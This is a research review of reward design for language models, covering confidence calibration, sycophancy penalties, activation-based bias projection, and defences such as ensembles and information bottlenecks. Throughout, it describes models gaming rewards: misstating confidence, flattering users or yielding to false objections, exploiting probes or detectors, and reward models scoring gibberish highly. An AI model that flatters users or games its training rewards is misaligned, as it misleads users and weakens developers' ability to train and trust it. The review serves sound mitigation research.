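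When Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison, DCPO again kept its accuracy, but its ECE on mathematics was 0.217, worse than RLCR's 0.159. Part of the reason may be that DCPO's reward uses the absolute difference between confidence and target, which is not a proper score. Suppose 60% of the sampled answers are right and the target is the average of the group's accuracy and the answer's own correctness, which gives 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. If the model can't tell which answers are right, it minimises the average absolute difference by stating 80% confidence rather than 60%.

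Lee and Lee kept the RLCR reward and also asked the model how confident it was in its reasoning. Their method, RL-ARC, subtracts a penalty when the answer is right but the model's confidence in it differs from its confidence in the reasoning, and when the answer is wrong but confidence in the reasoning is high. Accuracy on the Llama model recovered from 52.1% to 56.7%, and ECE on unfamiliar tasks fell from 0.28 to 0.19. But the extra penalties give the model an incentive to understate its confidence. If both have a weight of 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating about 48% confidence in its answer. Part of the improvement could therefore come from this understatement offsetting existing overconfidence, which would stop helping once a model was no longer overconfident.

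A simpler way to protect accuracy is to train the model only to judge answers that have already been generated, so it cannot fail on purpose. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*. They sampled many answers to each question, measured how much the meanings varied, and converted that variation into a probability of error, which they used as the training target. On trivia questions like those used in training, ECE was 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for a model trained on the Brier score. On school mathematics problems, it was 3.15%, compared with 33.28% for the Brier model and 32.22% for the model before training. The two trained models were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in mathematics, so the advantage there came from the level of confidence.

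### Confidence that settles on a few numbers

Models that state confidence as text tend to use only a few values, such as 90% and 95%, whether their answers are right or wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this pattern persists throughout calibration training and limits how many other values the model produces. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already produces, so a model that almost never outputs "40%" gets little chance to learn when 40% is appropriate. A supervised warm-up before reinforcement learning improved calibration for all five methods tested, without reducing accuracy.

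Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, measures confidence from token probabilities instead of a stated number. It reserves two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and uses the probability of the first relative to the second. Because this value varies smoothly with the model's parameters, training can adjust it directly instead of relying on the model to sample a better number. When the researchers kept only the 80% of each method's mathematics answers with the highest confidence, 96.2% of CREDO's were correct, compared with 91.0% of RLCR's. CREDO was also more accurate overall, so its confidence scores don't account for the whole difference.

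*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) also drops the stated number. It rewards the model when its right answers agree with one another and when its wrong answers disagree, and uses the amount of agreement as the confidence. With both methods, users see the confidence only if the software around the model displays it.

### Does training for agreement damage calibration?

Flattery and overconfidence might grow together, since a model that learns to endorse false claims may also become less able to tell what is true. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO to agree with planted wrong answers. The reward was 1 for agreement, −1 for contradiction and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident language.

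Despite the paper's title, calibration did not collapse. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 before training and 0.103 afterwards, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). After a standard statistical correction, the sycophantic model's ECE was 0.042, lower than the original model's 0.060.

The experiment doesn't rule out damage either. The training was short, and in a small check beforehand the model had corrected the planted error in two of three cases. Sahoo also measured confidence from the probabilities of the four answer letters rather than from the text the model wrote. The prose users read could become more assertive while those probabilities stayed the same.

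### Questions with no answer key

The same gap between a measured number and ordinary prose also limits calibration rewards. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models answered questions without being asked to state their confidence, and 75.3% of their wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.56. When questions left out information needed to answer them, only 5.7% of attempted answers noted the gap or stated an assumption. A reward that improves the number a model gives on request may not change how the model expresses uncertainty when it isn't asked.

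These rewards also cover a narrow range of tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that existing methods train models to state their confidence in a single immediate answer, not in whether a long series of actions will succeed. Tan and colleagues assume that each answer is entirely right or wrong and leave partial credit to future work.

The largest gap is in advice and argument, where persuasion matters most and there is often no answer key. Nobody can mark "you should accept the job" as correct at the time the model says it. A developer could break a long answer into factual claims and score the confidence of each, and Tan and colleagues describe a method that does this sentence by sentence. But this scoring still needs a judge of the facts, and an answer can mislead by omission even if every sentence is well calibrated.

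Agreement between sampled answers can be measured without knowing the correct answer, but it only measures consistency. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in every sample and appear certain. The preference-based remedies from Leng and colleagues also work without known correct answers, because they treat a high reward score as the sign of a good answer. If raters prefer a persuasive but false argument, these remedies will train the model to state it with more confidence.

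## How can a reward stop paying for agreement and flattery?

A model can state its confidence accurately when asked and still abandon a right answer as soon as a user objects. It can also praise a poem more warmly because the user says they like it. It is hard to keep a reward from encouraging these forms of sycophancy because users are often right, and the model should then agree with them.

### When training makes agreement more common

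The covariance result from Shapira and colleagues gives an exact condition for when optimisation increases sycophancy. Take a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Then:

change in agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / average of exp(r/β)

Agreement rises when agreeing answers are over-represented among the high-scoring ones. Because A takes only two values, the same result can be written as:

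change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / average of exp(r/β)

Here p is the starting rate of agreement, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Under weak optimisation, only the sign of the *mean gap* matters. The mean gap is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones.

Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, agreeing answers score 1.0, correcting answers score 0.5, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7, which raises agreement to about 54%. A model that started at 2% would reach only about 5%, because p × (1 − p) is small when p, the starting rate of agreement, is close to zero. Training therefore adds little sycophancy to a model that already gives the correct answer with high probability whatever the user believes.

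The mean gap is a less reliable guide when optimisation is strong. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1.0, while half the agreeing answers score 0.5 and half score 1.5, so the two averages are equal. Agreement stays at about 30% at β = 5, but rises to about 40% with stronger optimisation at β = 0.5, because the highest-scoring answers all agree with the user.

In this theory, the gap comes from comparisons in which raters choose between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Comparisons between two agreeing answers train the reward model to rank those answers, but not to rank agreement against correction.

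As described earlier, the mean gap was positive for 30 to 40% of the tested prompts, and its sign predicted whether best-of-N selection made sycophancy more or less common. Positive gaps were slightly more common when the user challenged an answer the model had already given than when the user suggested a wrong answer.

### The smallest penalty that prevents an increase

Shapira and colleagues then looked for a correction that would change as little else as possible. They considered every policy that agrees with the false belief no more often than the starting model does, and proved that exactly one of them is closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. A developer can obtain it by subtracting a penalty λ from the score of each agreeing answer:

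λ = max(0, β × log(m₁/m₀))

In the first example, m₁ is e² and m₀ is e, so λ is 0.5. Both kinds of answer then score 0.5, and agreement stays at 30%. In the example with equal averages, λ is about 0.22 at β = 0.5. A developer who set the penalty to the gap between the averages would set it to zero and miss the problem.

This penalty leaves the starting model's sycophancy in place. A penalty of 1.0 in the first example would bring agreement down to about 14%, but it would also move the policy further from the one the original reward favours.

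Calculating λ separately for each prompt would take too much computation, and the results might not apply to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This penalty keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, though agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

They proved that the correction is optimal but did not test it in training. The correction depends on a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because users often imply their beliefs and a model can endorse those beliefs through selective framing. If the detector makes systematic errors, the model will tend to learn to exploit them.

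### Penalising flattery from inside the reward model

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested a similar penalty earlier, in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe on the internal activations of a 13-billion-parameter reward model. The probe gives each answer a sycophancy score S, and the corrected reward is r − λS.

To set λ, they sampled 32 answers for each poem in a set and chose the value that made the penalty's standard deviation three quarters of the reward's. If the rewards for a typical poem have a standard deviation of 1.2 and the sycophancy scores have one of 3.0, λ is 0.3. The original reward therefore influences the ranking more than the penalty does.

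The flattery test had a language model comment on each of 300 poems three times: once with no hint of the user's opinion, once after the user said they really liked the poem, and once after the user said they really disliked it. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. If the comments are more positive than the neutral ones for 80% of poems when the user likes them, and for 10% when the user dislikes them, the "positivity gap" is 70 points.

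As N increased to 32 in best-of-N selection, the gap widened under the original reward and narrowed under the corrected one. Measuring the gap doesn't require anyone to decide whether a poem is good, but a model that lavishly praised every poem would have a gap of zero.

Papadatos and Freedman left it to later work to study how their method affects the general quality of answers. They also used only best-of-N selection, whereas a policy trained against the same probe could learn to write flattery that the probe does not detect.

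### Separating pressure from evidence

A reward that simply discourages a model from changing its answer can make it keep that answer even when given good evidence against it. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes giving in to pressure from responding to evidence. A user who explains how a drug works offers evidence, while one who says "as a doctor, you should agree with me" applies pressure.

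Researchers built 800 groups of prompts in mathematics, physics, political science and matters of opinion. Each group has one question and two passages of evidence that support opposite conclusions. The model first answers from each passage without pressure, which gives two baseline answers. Then a user claims authority, at one of three levels of strength, and always argues for the same conclusion. A small language-inference model estimates how likely a baseline answer is to entail or contradict the new answer.

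Three of the five reward terms compare the new answer with the baseline for the same evidence:

- pressure resistance = 1 − P(contradicts)
- fidelity to evidence = P(entails)
- position = P(entails) − P(contradicts), used only when the evidence opposes the user

The table shows why one term would not be enough. The probabilities are invented, and the evidence in this case opposes the user.

| Answer | P(entails) | P(contradicts) | Pressure resistance | Fidelity | Position |
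|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Stays vague | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Gives in to the user | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.80 |

A vague answer scores almost the maximum on the term for pressure resistance, but low on the other two terms. A fourth term penalises hedging and agreeing with the user's opinion, and a fifth gives extra weight to the baseline in mathematics and physics.

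After a supervised warm-up, the researchers trained models with GRPO on the weighted sum. They tested five models on SycophancyEval, a benchmark with kinds of pressure absent from the training data. When the prompt suggested a wrong answer, sycophancy fell by 16 to 17 points in every model. For Llama 3.1 it fell from 71.5% to 55.0%, so the model still followed the suggestion more than half the time. The tendency to give warmer feedback on the user's own work fell by 2 to 7 points.

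Improvements were smaller on held-out prompts similar to the training prompts, because the models already did well on them. Averaged over seven models, the share of answers in which the model kept its position under pressure rose from 96.1% to 97.2% on factual questions and from 94.2% to 96.6% on matters of opinion.

In most cases, removing one of the five reward terms worsened the behaviour it was meant to control. Without the penalty on agreement and hedging, for example, a score for bland agreement rose from 0 to 0.29. This is weaker evidence than the SycophancyEval result, because the same language-inference model supplied both the rewards and these measurements. Training did not reduce two subtler kinds of sycophancy: accepting the way a user frames a question, and siding with the user in a moral conflict. Avoiding either requires a model to challenge a premise, which none of the five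 terms rewards directly.

The baselines are the model's own answers, so they can be wrong. If the model misreads the evidence when nobody is pressuring it, the reward trains it to repeat that mistake under pressure.

### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tried to reduce sycophancy without using correct answers, human preferences or an agreement detector. They borrowed the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule from surveys that rewards respondents for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted.

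The respondents here are 64 answers that one model gives to the same true-or-false question, after a user has stated an opinion. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of how people would answer. Its reward is:

log(actual share giving this answer / predicted share) − KL(actual shares ‖ this response's prediction)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of all the predictions. Suppose the user says that a claim is true, 60% of the responses agree, and 40% say it is false. Every response predicted that 75% would say "true" and 25% would say "false". The first part of the reward is then log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 for "true" and log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 for "false". The second part is about −0.05 for every response, so training favours "false" even though most responses said "true".

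The idea is that a model whose own belief conflicts with the user's claim will produce more dissenting answers than it predicts. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large group, under certain assumptions, an answer that just copies the user receives a lower average reward than one that reports the model's own belief. The proof doesn't show that training will lead to honest behaviour, and an honest report of a mistaken belief is still wrong. If all 64 responses agree with the user and confidently predict that the others will too, they all receive zero reward and the model learns nothing from them.

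On 100 test questions, the model SmolLM3-3B changed its answer in response to the user's opinion 23% of the time before training and 4% afterwards. Its accuracy rose from 80% to 93% when the user stated an opinion and fell by two points when the user did not. Three of the four other models barely changed on the same test, although all of them held their positions somewhat longer in conversations with repeated pushback.

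The experiments also cast doubt on the theory, which doesn't explain why rewarding only the accuracy of the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full rule did. Rewarding only surprisingly common answers made the model give the same answer to every question. Such a model never changes its answer under pressure, so it can look free of sycophancy even though it is right only about half the time.

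Where correct labels exist, using them takes less computation. Mytsyk and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on examples in which the right answer did not depend on the user's stated opinion. The model then changed its answer only 1% of the time, and this method needed about one eightieth of the computation.

### When no single example looks sycophantic

All these corrections rely on detecting something in an individual answer, or in a group of answers to one prompt. But a model can also become sycophantic when trained on data with hardly any sycophantic answers. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found this in OLMo 3, whose training data is public, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*.

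One test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly. A user objected to the answers with remarks such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The 7-billion-parameter model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before direct preference optimization (DPO) and 32% of the time after it.

Blank and colleagues had an AI judge score all the pairs and found that agreement was slightly less common in the chosen answers (5.9%) than in the rejected ones (6.4%). When only one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time. This is the opposite of the pattern that Shapira and colleagues' work would lead one to look for, in which agreeing answers beat correcting ones.

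They traced the effect to the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. In the test where users objected, the larger model gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. OLMo 3 apparently learned this difference through DPO, along with the difference in quality.

Reversing the labels supports that explanation. Training on these pairs with the original labels produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed so that the small model's answers counted as better. Across 15 pairs of writers, the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates.

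The formula for the change in agreement still applies, because it takes the reward as given, but the attempt to find the cause in comparisons between agreeing and correcting answers fails here. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons for every prompt, whereas the training data contained hardly any arguments with a user, so OLMo 3 had to generalise to them from ordinary requests.

Blank and colleagues suggest taking the chosen and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic. They also tried removing suspicious pairs of answers from the training data. They ranked the pairs by how closely the difference in the model's activations between the two answers matched the change that direct preference optimization (DPO) had caused. Even removing the top 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy.

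### Penalising reliance on a sycophancy direction

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) left this training data unchanged but altered what the model could learn from it. They distinguish between *expressing* a concept and *relying* on it. A reward model may need to detect that an answer agrees with the user, but it should not score the answer higher for that reason.

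Researchers found a sycophancy direction by averaging a model's activations separately over replies that gave in to an objecting user and replies that held firm, then subtracting one average from the other. Pushing the activations along the best version of this direction could set the share of answers that changed after a challenge anywhere from 0% to 90%, so the direction affects the model's behaviour.

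During DPO, they added a penalty for relying on the direction:

loss = DPO loss + λ × average of (presence × sensitivity)²

Presence is how strongly the direction appears in the activations. Sensitivity is how much a small shift in the activations along that direction would change the model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. With a presence of 2 and a sensitivity of 0.3, the squared term is 0.36. If the sensitivity falls to zero, so does the penalty, even though the model still represents the concept.

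Filtering the data and penalising individual answers both reduced sycophancy but also lost some of the improvement from DPO, roughly the same trade-off as lowering the learning rate. The penalty on reliance kept sycophancy near its level before DPO, while average accuracy on six benchmarks stayed near its level after ordinary DPO. It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, with values of λ between 0.1 and 1.

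Penalising individual answers probably failed because sycophancy was so rare. Fel and colleagues' AI judge found it in fewer than 1% of the examples. This is consistent with the results of Papadatos and Freedman, who selected among comments that visibly differed in flattery.

Training against a direction can also make it less useful for monitoring. The original direction's AUROC for distinguishing replies where the model gave in from those where it held firm fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly fitted probe still separated them perfectly. The model therefore still represented the concept, but somewhat differently.

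The researchers built and tested the direction on the same kind of exchange, in which a user disputes an answer to a multiple-choice question. The results don't show whether the penalty would reduce flattery or agreement with a bad plan. The researchers also used DPO, which has no separate reward model, so the method still needs to be tested with one.

### Values written into a judge's rubric

Developers increasingly have an AI judge score answers against a written rubric, and the rubric can introduce sycophancy even if no human rater prefers sycophantic answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics and human preferences as possible sources of sycophancy.

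Human preference data showed only a weak signal in favour of agreement, measured as how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other one, minus how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as with valid factual claims. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the choice of annotators and instructions may matter a good deal.

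To study rubrics, the researchers started from 3,602 values that AI systems express in conversation and picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. A language model then wrote rubrics for these values without any mention of sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

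They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on each rubric, and on a matching rubric that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the original rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral one.

The average gap of three points across 20 pairs of training runs is modest, but it is unlikely to be chance because all 20 gaps go in the same direction. The gap for any single value is less certain. Each rate comes from about 3,300 test prompts, so its margin of error is roughly 1.6 points either way. The margin for the difference between two rates is about 2.3 points, not counting any variation between training runs. The researchers also chose values that seemed likely to have this effect. When they picked 20 values at random, the gaps went both ways. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant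 rubric can teach sycophancy, but not how often this happens in practice.

Putting a short profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 existing models. A developer who trains and tests a reward only on prompts without such profiles could miss this increase.

### What if the user is right?

A penalty on agreement also lowers the reward for agreeing with users who are right. Suppose a user makes a true claim, and the reward model scores an agreeing answer 1.0 and a contradicting answer 0.7. A penalty of 0.5 on all agreement lowers the first score to 0.5, so the contradicting answer now scores higher.

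Shapira and colleagues avoid this by applying their penalty only when the user's belief is false. That requires a second detector, for false beliefs, and its errors matter more when most users are right. If 800 of 1,000 prompts contain a true belief and 200 a false one, a detector that is right 90% of the time on each kind would flag 180 of the false beliefs, but also 80 of the true ones. Nearly a third of the penalties would fall on prompts where the user was right.

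The objection applies differently to the other methods. Mohsin and colleagues penalise agreement even when the evidence supports the user, which works against the term that rewards fidelity to evidence. The Bayesian Truth Serum does not penalise agreement itself, but Mytsyk and colleagues count every changed answer as sycophantic, even a change from wrong to right.

Both Blank and colleagues and Fel and colleagues tested only objections to correct answers. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on their test, but it would also keep a wrong answer after a user pointed out the mistake. A better test would include equal numbers of valid and invalid objections, and count both when the model rejects a valid one and when it accepts an invalid one.

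Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader comes closer to this. It considers whether the user's claim is valid, unsupported, contested or a matter of personal values, then classifies the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Agreement counts against the model only when the claim needed correction. The grader matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 examples. However, its main measure doesn't count needless contradiction of valid claims, so a developer who used it as a reward would need a separate penalty for such contradictions.

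When a question has a known answer, the developer can reward correctness and include both users who are right and users who are wrong, so that agreement alone is not rewarded. When Mytsyk and colleagues rewarded only correctness, their model changed its answer about 5% of the time, and its accuracy under pressure rose by 17 points. A poem or a personal decision has no known answer, but the developer can still change only the user's stated opinion and check whether the model's assessment changes with it.

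## Can a reward model be cleaned of its biases, including ones nobody has named?

Most of the corrections described so far retrain a reward model or add a penalty for one known fault. A developer who downloads a reward model may want to fix several faults without retraining it and also worry about faults that nobody has identified. Some researchers edit a known bias out of the reward model's internal activations, while others try to make the reward model, or the training that uses it, harder to exploit in general.

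### An audit of five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five open reward models in 2026. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the Llama version that topped the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The other two are a model from the research institute AllenAI and a 2023 model based on DeBERTa. Most of the test questions had known answers, so the researchers could check whether a bias made a reward model prefer a wrong answer.

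To test for length bias, they used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each problem, they collected a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length, then had a language model rewrite the correct one at nearly three times the length. A reward model without a length bias would pick the correct solution equally often whether or not it had been lengthened. To test for hedging bias, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. To test for sycophancy, they had the user suggest a wrong answer, and counted only questions that the reward model judged correctly without the suggestion.

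| Reward model | Picks the correct answer when it is concise | Picks the correct answer when it is wordy | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Backs the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
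| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |

DeBERTa has the classic length bias. It usually picks the correct solution when that solution is longer, but does no better than guessing when it is concise. The four newer models show the overcorrection described earlier and mark down correct answers for being wordy. A hedge lowers accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models, with a range of 9.4 to 30.6. Even the least sycophantic model backs a user's wrong answer about 24% of the time, although it can identify the right answer by itself.

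The audit also covered two less-studied biases in reward models, one of which is answer position. When Fein and colleagues moved the correct option between A, B, C and D, the models' accuracy changed. It varied most for DeBERTa on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 28 points across positions.

The other is a preference for the writing style of particular language models. The researchers measured how likely each of 4,800 answers was under one language model, compared with the median for nine others, and correlated the result with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the variation in how the reward model ranks answers. Some of this preference may be justified, since answers that resemble Qwen2.5-7B's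 writing could also be better on average.

### Projecting a bias out

The repair edits activations and leaves the reward model's weights alone:

1. Collect answers that differ in one feature, such as wordy and concise versions of the same correct solution.
2. Run them through the reward model and record the activations h in the last layer before the score.
3. Average the activations of each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives a direction p.
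4. For every new answer, remove the part of h that lies along p and compute the score from the rest.

In symbols:

p = (average h with the feature − average h without it) / length of that difference

new h = h − α × (p · h) × p

The dot product p · h measures how far the activations extend along the direction, and α, normally 1, sets the strength of the repair. To remove several biases at once, the researchers first make the directions perpendicular to one another, so that the repair doesn't subtract the same component twice.

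Most reward models compute the score as w · h plus a constant, where w holds the weights of the final layer. In that case the repair amounts to a correction to the score:

new score = r − α × (w · p) × (p · h)

This resembles the probe penalty that Papadatos and Freedman used against flattery, but here the reward model's own weights determine the size and sign of the correction. Suppose a reward model penalises wordiness, with w · p = −0.4. It scores a wordy correct answer 1.2 (p · h = 3) and a concise wrong answer 1.5 (p · h = 1). The repair adds 1.2 to the correct answer and 0.4 to the wrong one, so the correct answer now scores higher, 2.4 to 1.9. In a reward model that over-rewards length, w · p is positive and the same steps lower the longer answer's score. The developer doesn't need to know in advance whether the bias raises or lowers scores.

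### What the repair achieved

The table shows each measure before and after a full-strength repair aimed at it. The third column gives the correlation between an answer's correctness and the confidence label ("low", "medium" or "high") with which the reward model scores it highest. The last column gives accuracy on GSM8K problems when the reward model picks the best of 64 solutions, before and after the length repair.

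| Reward model | Picks the correct answer when it is wordy | Points lost to a hedge | Confidence correlation | Best-of-64 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 27.1 → 0.8 | 0.35 → 0.13 | 68.3% → 68.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 71.0% → 81.4% | 23.1 → 1.8 | 0.18 → 0.39 | 71.9% → 71.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 67.5% → 75.9% | 30.6 → −1.5 | 0.07 → 0.15 | 65.8% → 65.7% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 56.2% → 75.5% | 22.6 → 0.5 | 0.27 → 0.10 | 71.5% → 71.3% |
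| DeBERTa | 83.7% → 46.6% | 9.4 → −3.6 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 32.8% → 36.4% |

The length repair recovered much of the lost accuracy in three of the newer models and made little difference to the fourth. DeBERTa's fall to 46.6% is also a success in one sense, because its high accuracy on wordy solutions had come from their length. Without that cue, its accuracy was close to chance.

The repair nearly eliminated the accuracy lost to hedging, but it disrupted part of the ranking of plain and hedged answers that Fein and colleagues had proposed. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the repair raised the rate at which Skywork Llama 8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer from 0.7% to 60.2%. But on questions the model judged correctly, the rate at which it preferred the plain version of the right answer fell from 100% to 59.9%.

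A bias toward confident answers is harder to correct, because stated confidence can indicate that an answer is right. Correction at full strength more than doubled the correlation between Skywork Qwen 8B's preference for confidence and correctness, to the highest value of any model tested, but at one and a half times that strength the correlation fell almost to zero. Full strength damaged the two Llama models, whose preference for confidence already tracked correctness better. Half strength raised AllenAI's correlation from 0.27 to 0.33 and left Skywork Llama's at 0.35. A developer therefore has to tune the correction strength, α, for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

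Results for answer position were mixed. On mathematics, the spread in accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 points to 4.3 for DeBERTa, but only from 17.2 to 16.0 for Skywork Qwen 0.6B.

Combining several repairs reduced general accuracy only slightly, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2. Fein and colleagues had decided to accept a loss of up to 5 points, which is generous, since the top five models on the leaderboard were within about 5 points of each other.

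The repair also did little to improve answer selection. Average best-of-64 accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and all of that gain came from DeBERTa. The other four models averaged 69.4% both before and after. In modern reward models, the repair changed the outcome of carefully constructed comparisons but did not help select correct solutions more often from ordinary samples.

For AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, the researchers built new length directions from its own prompts. Answers chosen with the repair beat those chosen without it by modest margins for four of the five models, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%, but lost for AllenAI's model, with a win rate of 46.2%. The average correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. It was 0.12 with the fitted curve of Huang and colleagues, because that method removes the trend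 across all prompts and can leave or even create one within a single prompt. Lamparth and colleagues later re-tested the projection for side effects on other biases.

### Why sycophancy resisted the repair

For sycophancy, Fein and colleagues derived the direction from answers that agreed with the user's suggestion and answers that didn't. Removing it often reduced agreement with users who were wrong, but it also did so with users who were right. On a varied set of reasoning tasks, Skywork Qwen 8B followed a wrong suggestion 36.5% of the time before the removal and 16.0% after it. On questions it got wrong without a suggestion, a correct one helped it 57.0% of the time before the removal and 16.8% after it. AllenAI's model got worse in both respects on mathematics. It followed wrong suggestions 88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%, and correct ones helped it 27.6% of the time, down from 96.3%.

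In a further test that suggests why, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate two groups of answers by their activations, removed the direction it had found, and trained another. For wordy and concise answers in AllenAI's model, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so a single direction held nearly all the information separating them. Hedging and position gave similar results. For sycophancy, the classifier had to distinguish agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one, and its AUROC was only 0.49 to 0.77 before any direction was removed. The activations clearly encode whether an answer agrees with the user, but contain little information about whether that agreement is harmful or helpful.

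The test was harder for sycophancy than for length. In an equivalent test for length, the classifier would have to separate padding from useful detail, and it might well fail at that too. Projection suits features that a reward model can safely ignore in every case, such as wordiness or an opening hedge, which don't affect whether a solution is correct. Agreement, however, is a fault only when the user is wrong, and a reward model can't identify those cases without the correct answer.

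The case that model style also resists projection is weaker. Fein and colleagues argue that no single direction can capture style because it is mixed with content in ways that depend on the prompt, but they don't report trying to repair it. In the classifier test, removing one direction lowered AUROC for style from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, which isn't very different from the results for the biases they could repair.

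### Hardening the reward model without a list

An audit finds only the faults that someone thought to test for. In two experiments in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), the top-ranked of the five audited models also gave average scores of 33.6 and 43.8 to gibberish, compared with 17.5 for answers from GPT-5.

The oldest general defence is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained separately on the same task. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) recount its history in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In 2024, Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and optimised a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If three reward models score one answer 2.2, 2.0 and 0.6, and another 1.5, 1.4 and 1.6, the first has a higher average (1.6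 against 1.5) but a lower minimum (0.6 against 1.4), so a policy trained on the lowest score would favour the second. Combining scores in this way reduced reward hacking in experiments with a gold reward model, but Eisenstein and colleagues found in the same year that policies still exploited spurious features on which all the members agreed.

Some arithmetic shows the limit. If each of n reward models has an error with variance s², and any two errors have correlation ρ, then:

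variance of the average error = s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ = 0.6, averaging three models reduces the variance by about 27%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than 40%. Even this assumes that the errors average out to zero. If all the models learned from raters who favoured long answers, averaging does not remove that preference.

Ensembles can also do harm when each member is weak. Ono and colleagues trained small policies to summarise posts and used a gold model to compare the summaries with ones written by people. Their ensemble had three smaller reward models, to keep its total size comparable with that of a single large one. For the smallest policy, training with the ensemble gave a win rate of 6.1%, compared with 21.0% for ordinary training and 15.7% before reinforcement learning.

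A cheaper option is to limit what a single reward model can use. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, do this with InfoRM, which passes each answer through a compressed internal code before scoring it. Training maximises:

information the code gives about the raters' choice − c × information the code keeps about the answer

In this information bottleneck, the weight c sets how strongly training compresses the answer. Keeping a detail adds a penalty, so training tends to discard details that don't help to predict the raters' choice.

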